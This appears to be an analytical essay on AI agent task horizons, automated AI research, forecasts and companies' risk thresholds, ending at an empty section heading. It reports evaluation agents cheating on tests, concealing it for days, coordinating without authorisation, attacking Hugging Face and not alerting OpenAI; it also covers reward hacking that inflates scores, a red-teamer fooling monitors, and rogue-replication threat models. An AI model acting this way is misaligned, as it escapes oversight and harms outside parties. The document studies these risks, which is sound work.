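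METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incident to a US Senate subcommittee in September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Around 1,200 of them joined a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 eventually helped compromise Hugging Face. Painter testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to conceal it, and that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

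Many agents recognised in writing that they had gone beyond their assignment. One noted that attacking external infrastructure was outside the intended scope, but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Defense One (2026) quoted Cotra describing the incident as "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases.

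Many smaller incidents preceded the attack. The Decoder reported that by the time METR called for independent investigations after the attack, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Anthropic found three incidents when it reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. In September, Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed a news report that put the total across companies far higher, although most of those incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. These counts are weak evidence of the horizon at which agents become dangerous, because they also depend on how many agents companies run, what they record as an incident and what they choose to disclose.

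The Hugging Face attack is more informative, though not about a horizon of exactly one day. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research prototype, which has no published horizon. Frontier models at the time probably had horizons between two working days and a work week. The agents were also operating with reduced safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how the same models would behave in ordinary use.

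The attack was harmful, and the agents acted against human direction for days. But OpenAI had launched them for a test, so they didn't have to earn money or find computers to get started. They also left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct much of what they did. On Apollo Research's scale, this looks more like a serious deviation than a loss of control that people struggled to contain. The attack doesn't refute METR's November verdict, since the agents neither replicated independently nor made research ten times faster.

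Still, the incident undermines some of the reasoning behind that verdict. In November 2025, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken sophisticated steps to hide their reasoning without being told to. Eight months later, agents were altering records to disguise how they had completed tasks. These attempts were detected, but evaluators could no longer cite the absence of such attempts as evidence of safety. The investigation also left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so its findings may understate how far the agents got.

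A day-long horizon may also be less reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents than when it runs a few. METR's November argument rested on what one agent could do in a single attempt. Hugging Face's reconstruction contains about 17,600 attacker actions, or roughly 25 for each of the 700 participants. If agents can share discoveries and divide up the work, a group can sustain an operation that would be too long or unreliable for any one of them.

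These agents' poor judgment is still the strongest evidence that they could not yet escape control permanently. That weakness persisted into November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves hiding from investigators, so the results are only indirect evidence about rogue deployments, but they suggest that strategic judgment still lagged as the software horizon approached a work week.

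## Week- and month-long horizons and the automation of AI research

Poor strategic judgment would probably get a rogue agent caught, but it matters less in AI research, where a person can supply the judgment and agents can do the rest. Agents doing this research also don't need to earn money or hide, because the company running them wants the work done. Many authors therefore set the danger point at the point where AI can do AI research, which might come before agents could survive on their own.

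The other reason is that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, which leaves people less time to test each model before the next one arrives. By METR's reasoning about code review, the largest speed-ups also require people to stop checking most of the agents' work. Faster progress would give people less warning than the old horizon trend suggests. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, agents' horizons would grow from a work week to a work month in about four months instead of eight.

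Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would leave people in a very bad position. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents, but concedes that it can't assume safety research will keep pace.

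### How the loop works and what slows it

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, puts the loop into one equation:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is how efficiently AI software uses computing power, $L$ is human research labour, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that AI hasn't automated, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much research gains from extra labour and computing power. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As $S$ and $C$ grow, AI becomes more capable and $f$ rises, which speeds up research further.

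Experiments are a major bottleneck because testing a new training method uses computing power, even if an agent wrote the code in minutes. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, towards the upper end of the range in METR's note, and computing power is fixed, making researchers ten times faster only doubles research output, and making them a hundred times faster only quadruples it.

Research taste, or judgment about which experiments to run, also limits progress because it determines how much a company learns from each experiment. Kwa's model treats taste and software engineering as a single skill, so it may understate how fast progress could get. An AI with better taste than any person could learn far more from the same computing power.

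### The horizons that forecasters required

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Its first major milestone is a "superhuman coder", which its *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs. Two forecasters expected such a system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require it.

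To date this milestone, the forecasters estimated the horizon and reliability a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks, and then when the trend would reach that level. They used 80% horizons. The requirement is a judgment, because anyone setting it has to decide how much to add for the messier work inside a company.

In their other method, the forecasters estimated when models would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR, and then separately added time to allow for everything else an engineer at a leading company has to do.

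The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, later built a more elaborate model around an "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo originally thought this would take an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026, he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

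Kokotajlo therefore cut the requirement by two-thirds in response to a single model, even though nobody had measured a horizon anywhere near either length. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was little more than an hour, nearly 11 doublings short of one work year. The revision was reasonable as an update of an educated guess, but its size shows how little evidence supported the guess.

Kokotajlo's threshold of one year at 80% is much higher than the one month at 50% that Kwa and colleagues chose in METR's 2025 paper. At the usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of four to five years, roughly 50 times METR's month. Some of the difference comes from the higher reliability and some from the allowance for messy work. METR's threshold also marks a possible catastrophe, while Kokotajlo's marks the replacement of a whole engineering staff.

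The allowance for messy work could be very large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will have 50% horizons of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. It puts the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. On that view, an agent could have a horizon of several years on the most easily checked work and still be unable to run a research programme. Other forecasters seem to think that an 80% horizon of one month on such tasks would be about enough.

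METR's simpler model doesn't use horizons, because Kwa considers them too poorly defined for this purpose. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the parameter for whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa instead starts from the share of research that AI had already automated in January 2026, estimated in the note at 25% to 50%. Going from 50% to 73% then requires AI's effective computing power (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67.

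With these inputs, the model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the work. Testing the model against the past is probably impossible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Kwa suggested that task horizons could help estimate how quickly better AI systems lead to more automation, perhaps with a correction for the gap between benchmarks and real work.

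By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also come to give coding uplift more weight than time horizon. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The project's forecasters doubted that anyone could say which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then two, that the part above one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the part above one would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

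| Forecast | Milestone | Horizon required | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder | 3 work years at 80% | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder | 1 work year at 80% | mid-2028 |
| Kwa, February 2026 (METR) | 99% of AI research automated | none | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | none | 2027 |

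A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. It exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even so, the November date is the earliest in the table, mainly because of new evidence from inside Anthropic.

### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Tasks of a few days fit well with a frontier horizon approaching a work week, although OpenAI's definition includes no required success rate.

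By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of research output. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person also reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

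"Intern" is a fair description of the agents. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic gave outsiders a much closer look. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

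The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

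METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

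METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but the redactions limit how well other people can check them.

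There is public evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are not public, and the case for a feedback loop depends on that attribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take that finding largely on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

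Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The planned sale gave Anthropic reasons both to look fast-moving and to protect its methods. METR took no payment for the work, and its judgment is more credible because it disclosed and criticised the redactions.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

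If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to find how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through both better software and more training compute, so if only software progress speeds up, it has to more than double for overall progress to double. After allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra puts the software speed-up at two to three times. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which gives four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace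 takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster, close to the twelve times that staff informally report.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If labour matters less than experiments, with an exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.5, the same software speed-up would require researchers to be 7 to 23 times faster. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4 for overall progress, Cotra's steps give a factor of only about three before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The staff's estimate is weak support because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, a criticism METR (2026) made of an Anthropic staff survey in May. METR also warned then that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

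Counting code doesn't show how much AI speeds up research either. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. A commenter on Kwa's analysis of the figure argued that if coding was originally half the job and the other half was a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double unless some of the code was wasted. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI sped up the other work too, that this work was never a strict bottleneck, or that much of the extra code was worth little.

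Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings that AI alone was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. When they extended the recent trend in AI's research taste, they projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations from their main model that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027.

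These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data. The main model had also just failed to predict the acceleration, and its builders were not sure why. Their 2027 forecast should be taken seriously, but much of the case for an earlier date depends on the true acceleration being closer to 2 than to 1.3.

Google DeepMind's reports are another reason for caution. According to Decrypt, the lab reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's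 leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in late November.

Both statements could be true. As ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep progress steady. AI may have supplied much of that extra effort at DeepMind, which would make it a major factor in the gains without raising the rate of progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October report covered.

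### AI research at a one-week horizon

Agents with a 50% horizon of about a work week can take on research tasks that last several days, and they have probably sped up progress noticeably at one leading developer, but they have not replaced the people who choose the research. By the usual rule of thumb, their 80% horizon would be about one working day. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of a work year, which is about 200 to 250 times as long.

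Acceleration therefore seems to need a much shorter horizon than full automation. If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers roughly reached METR's tenfold criterion less than a year after METR's 20-hour verdict. The best public models had horizons of roughly 20 to 40 hours when the researchers reached it, so the danger horizon for research automation would be close to one work week, or perhaps somewhat longer if Anthropic was using stronger internal models. If researchers are only three times faster, the danger horizon is still some way off. DeepMind's steady progress also suggests that the same horizon can affect companies quite differently.

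People at these companies still decide which experiments to run and can refuse to scale up a model, so this acceleration is not itself a loss of control. They would lose much of that protection if agents also took over the planning. A horizon measured on automatically scored tasks gives little warning of when that will happen.

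## Whether danger starts at a line or rises by degrees

The term "danger horizon" suggests a line between safe and dangerous agents. People who speak of such a line may mean that risk jumps once agents reach some horizon, or only that it rises smoothly but very steeply. Or they may think that risk has no natural threshold, but that companies and governments should set one because a rule needs a trigger. These claims need different evidence, and someone can consistently deny that risk jumps and still want the rule.

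### The case for a jump

The best argument for a real jump in danger is that some dangerous processes are self-reinforcing. Suppose each copy of a rogue agent pays for *R* new copies, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If *R* is 0.9, a thousand copies dwindle to about 120 after twenty rounds of copying. If *R* is 1.1, they grow to about 6,700. A small improvement in earning money or avoiding detection could therefore decide whether the agents die out or spread.

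Oversight might fail abruptly too. The METR researcher who played a rogue agent inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) concluded that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the scheme almost immediately. That check works only on a model that writes its plans down, so a modest gain in the ability to plan without writing could remove a large part of the protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its safety argument that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

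These are good reasons to expect abrupt outcomes, but they don't establish the horizon at which danger starts. *R* depends on cloud companies and fraud investigators as well as on the agents, so the horizon at which it passes 1 would vary from place to place and could rise as defences improve. Growth is also slow just past that point. When *R* is 1.1, the population takes about seven rounds to double, which gives defenders some time to push *R* back down.

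### How steep a smooth rise can be

Someone who thinks risk is smooth can still think it rises fast, and an invented curve shows how much depends on the rate:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{H}{H_{50}}\right)^{k}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that frontier agents are capable enough for a given route to loss of control, $H$ is the frontier horizon, $H_{50}$ is the horizon at which $p$ is 50%, and $k$ sets how steeply $p$ rises with $H$. The left-hand side is the odds. Going from a 1% chance to a 99% chance raises the odds from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by $2^k$, so the rise takes $13.3/k$ doublings of the horizon.

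The table sets $H_{50}$ at one work month, or 167 hours, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| *k* | Horizon at 1% | Horizon at 99% | Doublings between them | Time between them | Chance at a work week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.7 hours | 16,500 hours | 13.3 | 4 years | 19% |
| 2 | 17 hours | 1,660 hours | 6.6 | 2 years | 5% |
| 4 | 53 hours | 527 hours | 3.3 | 1 year | 0.3% |
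| 16 | 125 hours | 223 hours | 0.8 | 3 months | almost 0 |

With $k$ = 1, "threshold" is a misleading word. The chance is already about one in five at a horizon of a work week and still only 92% at a work year, with no abrupt change at 167 hours. With $k$ = 4, the chance goes from negligible to near-certain within a year. A government that takes a year to pass a law would experience that as a threshold, and with $k$ = 16 almost anyone would.

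METR's measurements suggest a low $k$ for a single task. The curve it fits to agents' results has the same form, so if the task stays fixed at 167 hours while the horizon grows, the odds of success rise with a $k$ of about 1. But a dangerous project may have many stages, and agents may get many tries at it. Suppose a plan has ten stages of 40 hours each, and each stage has a $k$ of 1. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance at each stage and completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts. If a hundred copies try independently, there is about a 9% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance passes 1% at a horizon of 26 hours and 99% at 110 hours, about two doublings later. With a single attempt, the same rise takes nine doublings.

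This is the strongest reason to expect a steep curve, because it needs no sudden change in the agents. Its weakness is that it assumes the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, and if all hundred fail for the same reason, they amount to a single attempt. Failed attempts may also alert defenders before the next one.

A smooth risk curve can also reflect uncertainty about where a sharp line lies. A 20% chance might mean that agents would succeed in one attempt out of five, in which case people should see some successes and many near misses while the risk is still moderate. It might instead mean that an analyst sees one chance in five that agents have already passed a sharp line, in which case there may be no small disasters first. The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some routes, such as minimal rogue deployments, come with visible failures,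 but they are much weaker evidence about routes that depend on agents staying hidden.

### A network that went from unsolved to always solved

The clearest recent example of a step is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to compromise it in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

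On other tests, the difference between these models looks far less like a step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on security challenges of graded difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade. On another set, designed to test attacks from start to finish, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

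How the test is scored also affects whether progress looks sudden or gradual. In an earlier AISI simulation with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in three of its ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Counting only complete successes would make this look like a sudden breakthrough, even though Opus 4.6 already got halfway on average. Success rates also hide progress once they reach 100%. Both Astra models always solved Zero Energy, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

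Models master different tasks at different times, so their average success rate can change smoothly even if success on each task comes suddenly. METR's curve pools tasks in this way, but on many individual tasks GPT-5 either succeeded at every attempt or failed at every attempt. Loss of control would result from particular projects, and the success rate on any one of them could rise more steeply than METR's average suggests.

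The Zero Energy result gives a rough idea of how much steeper. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 10%, the odds of success rose at least 32-fold, or five doublings. With $k$ = 1 and a 3.6-month doubling time, that rise would take a year and a half, which is too long because both models date from 2026. With $k$ = 4 it would take about four and a half months, which is much more plausible. This estimate assumes that hacking ability grew at the same pace as the software horizon, and GPT-6 Astra may have been an unusually large advance.

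Results from one network can't show how steeply risk rises in general. AISI built Zero Energy to be too hard for existing models, and a test at the edge of what models can do is the most likely kind to show a sudden jump. The network also had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had the models' safeguards disabled. The models didn't have to earn money or stay hidden for months. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to foresee a dangerous ability from a single pass-or-fail test, because this test produced no intermediate score to act on.

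### Lines that companies have drawn

A rule may need a line even if danger rises by degrees. Nobody becomes a dangerous driver at exactly one kilometre per hour over the speed limit, but drivers know the limit and police can enforce it. Setting a line in advance also makes it harder for a company to excuse itself later, when it has an expensive new model ready and rivals close behind. The objection is that drivers have speedometers and can't change the speed limit, while AI companies rely on their own uncertain measurements of progress and can rewrite their own policies.

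Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for AI research, none of which includes a task length. The table paraphrases the thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Line based on the speed of progress | Line based on replacing researchers |
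|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress at twice its earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause | AI could replace all research staff at up to about five times the cost |
| OpenAI | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI could fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at comparable cost |

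OpenAI also has a lower threshold, at which AI helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind has separate levels for models that might use reasoning to evade oversight, and Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage with irreversible consequences.

Anthropic and OpenAI both track nearly the same quantity, the speedup in AI progress, but Anthropic sets its threshold at two times and OpenAI at five. This difference is what one would expect if people choose the thresholds for convenience. If research became dangerous at one particular speed, at least one of the companies would have the wrong number. Neither figure is comparable with METR's tenfold criterion, which concerns the speed of researchers rather than of AI progress.

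Even a precise word like "twice" is open to interpretation, as "substantially" is. Cotra explains that Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research. Someone has to decide when that period ended and which measure of progress to use. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration depended on whether it included other developers' models.

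OpenAI handled doubt about its line for cyberattacks in another way. Its "Critical" level covers a model that can attack many well-protected systems without human help, and "many" is similarly vague. But before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it strengthened its safeguards without having to settle whether the model had. This standard errs towards caution, but poor tests alone can lead a company to treat a model as over the line, which gives the company a reason to build better tests.

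A developer can move its line, as Anthropic has done. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required stronger safeguards and a further assessment to deploy a model beyond an existing threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

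Anthropic published four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between late February and early July 2026. The threshold for automated research changed between its February and August Risk Reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the new definitions replaced simple statements with more specific ones. More specific definitions seem better, and a company should be able to fix one that doesn't work. But when a company redefines a line just as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse. A company is also most tempted to move a line when crossing it has severe consequences, so a line that would force a pause may be the hardest to keep in place.

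### The dispute over Anthropic's July models

Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered February to July 2026, rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before because the company's best task-based tests were saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The speedup was therefore just below the threshold Anthropic had set.

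Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall acceleration above two plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

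In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a capability level set below the dangerous one to leave time to act. These judgments are consistent because models are supposed to reach an early-warning threshold while risk is still low, so low risk is not evidence that a model is below it.

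Anthropic's "not yet" was a fair answer if crossing the threshold means that progress has more likely than not doubled. Its best guess was a factor of under two, it thought the true figure was probably lower still, and a company that announced every plausible crossing would raise many false alarms. But its private wording shows that it couldn't rule out a doubling, and the dispute is mostly about whether that is enough to count as crossing the threshold.

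The second question is better for an early warning. Nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2, so a company gains little safety by waiting until it is confident that it has passed 2. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary precautions, while a missed crossing uses up time the threshold was meant to provide. The strongest objection is that uncertainty this wide could keep the alarm on permanently. A company can address this by taking modest precautions when a crossing is plausible and stronger ones when it is likely.

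By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that it already had. Earlier estimates had suggested the same but weren't decisive. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, and a later estimate was about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. A series of rising estimates shows the change much better than a yes or no answer about whether acceleration has reached two. But the threshold was still useful because Anthropic had to state which side it was on, which gave METR a specific claim to dispute.

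### Assessing risk at regular intervals

The main alternative to a single threshold is to assess the size of the risk at regular intervals. These assessments can account for safeguards as well as abilities, and they can reflect changes that a single threshold would miss. For example, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August report.

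These reports also let outsiders correct mistakes. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate entry-level research jobs. METR found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated. After METR reviewed the report, Anthropic prepared changes to the public version, and METR published a second review to cover them. A report that only listed a threshold as "not crossed" would have given METR much less to check.

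But a company can quietly adjust a rating more easily than a line. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much risk separates "low" from the next level up, or what the company would have to do on reaching it. A 186-page report is also hard to read in full. And outside reviewers see only what the company lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but readers had no independent evidence to check the company's account against.

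Whether regular assessment works also depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and a company puts the chance of sufficient capability at 5%, then reports again six months later. With a steepness of $k$ = 1, the chance has risen to 14%, and the company still has time to respond. With $k$ = 4, it has risen to 84%, so most of the curve's rise happened between reports.

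*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a commitment that deals with this directly. A company would work out how fast it could safely advance its overall capabilities, and promise to go no faster. With $k$ = 4, keeping a 5% chance from rising above 10% between assessments would mean letting the horizon grow by no more than about a fifth. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that growth takes about a month, so the company would have to assess its models monthly or slow down. Forethought allows an exception if keeping the promise would make the company fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for abandoning its pause commitment, companies might invoke that exception quite often.

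## How benchmark horizons compare with real work

A danger horizon based on human projects describes how long real work takes, but METR measures horizons on self-contained tasks, most of which a program can score. Comparing the two requires a correction factor. If an agent has a benchmark horizon of 40 hours but can handle only two-hour jobs in a real workplace, the factor is 20.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published enough data about their own agents to estimate this factor for AI research. It is roughly 20 at 50% success and 30 to 40 at 80%. Neither figure is stable, and for some kinds of dangerous work the right factor is probably much smaller.

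### Why agents do worse at real work

People who ask a colleague for help leave out most of the background because they assume the colleague knows the code and remembers which experiments failed. METR's tasks come with everything a newcomer needs. Missing context slows people down too, as it did METR's contractors when they worked on its code, so this part of the gap between benchmarks and real work isn't specific to AI.

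Real goals are also harder to state, and often a person has to judge the result. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether it solves the problem the requester had in mind. Training probably makes the difference larger, because agents get the most practice at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

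By training on problems similar to those in METR's suite, a company could unintentionally lengthen its models' measured horizons without improving their other work. *How to game the METR plot* objects that 14 prompts, with publicly known topics, dominated discussion of AI in 2025. METR has since enlarged its suite, so the objection is weaker for later models.

Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, can distort a horizon even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. For the earlier GPT-5.4, gentic.news gives 5.7 hours and about 13 hours. Counting cheating as success therefore multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by about two and GPT-5.6 Sol's by at least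 24. METR's headline figures count cheating as failure, which solves the problem as long as reviewers catch the cheating. A benchmark without such reviewers could need a large correction for cheating alone, and the correction would be different for every model.

### OpenAI's and Google's own figures

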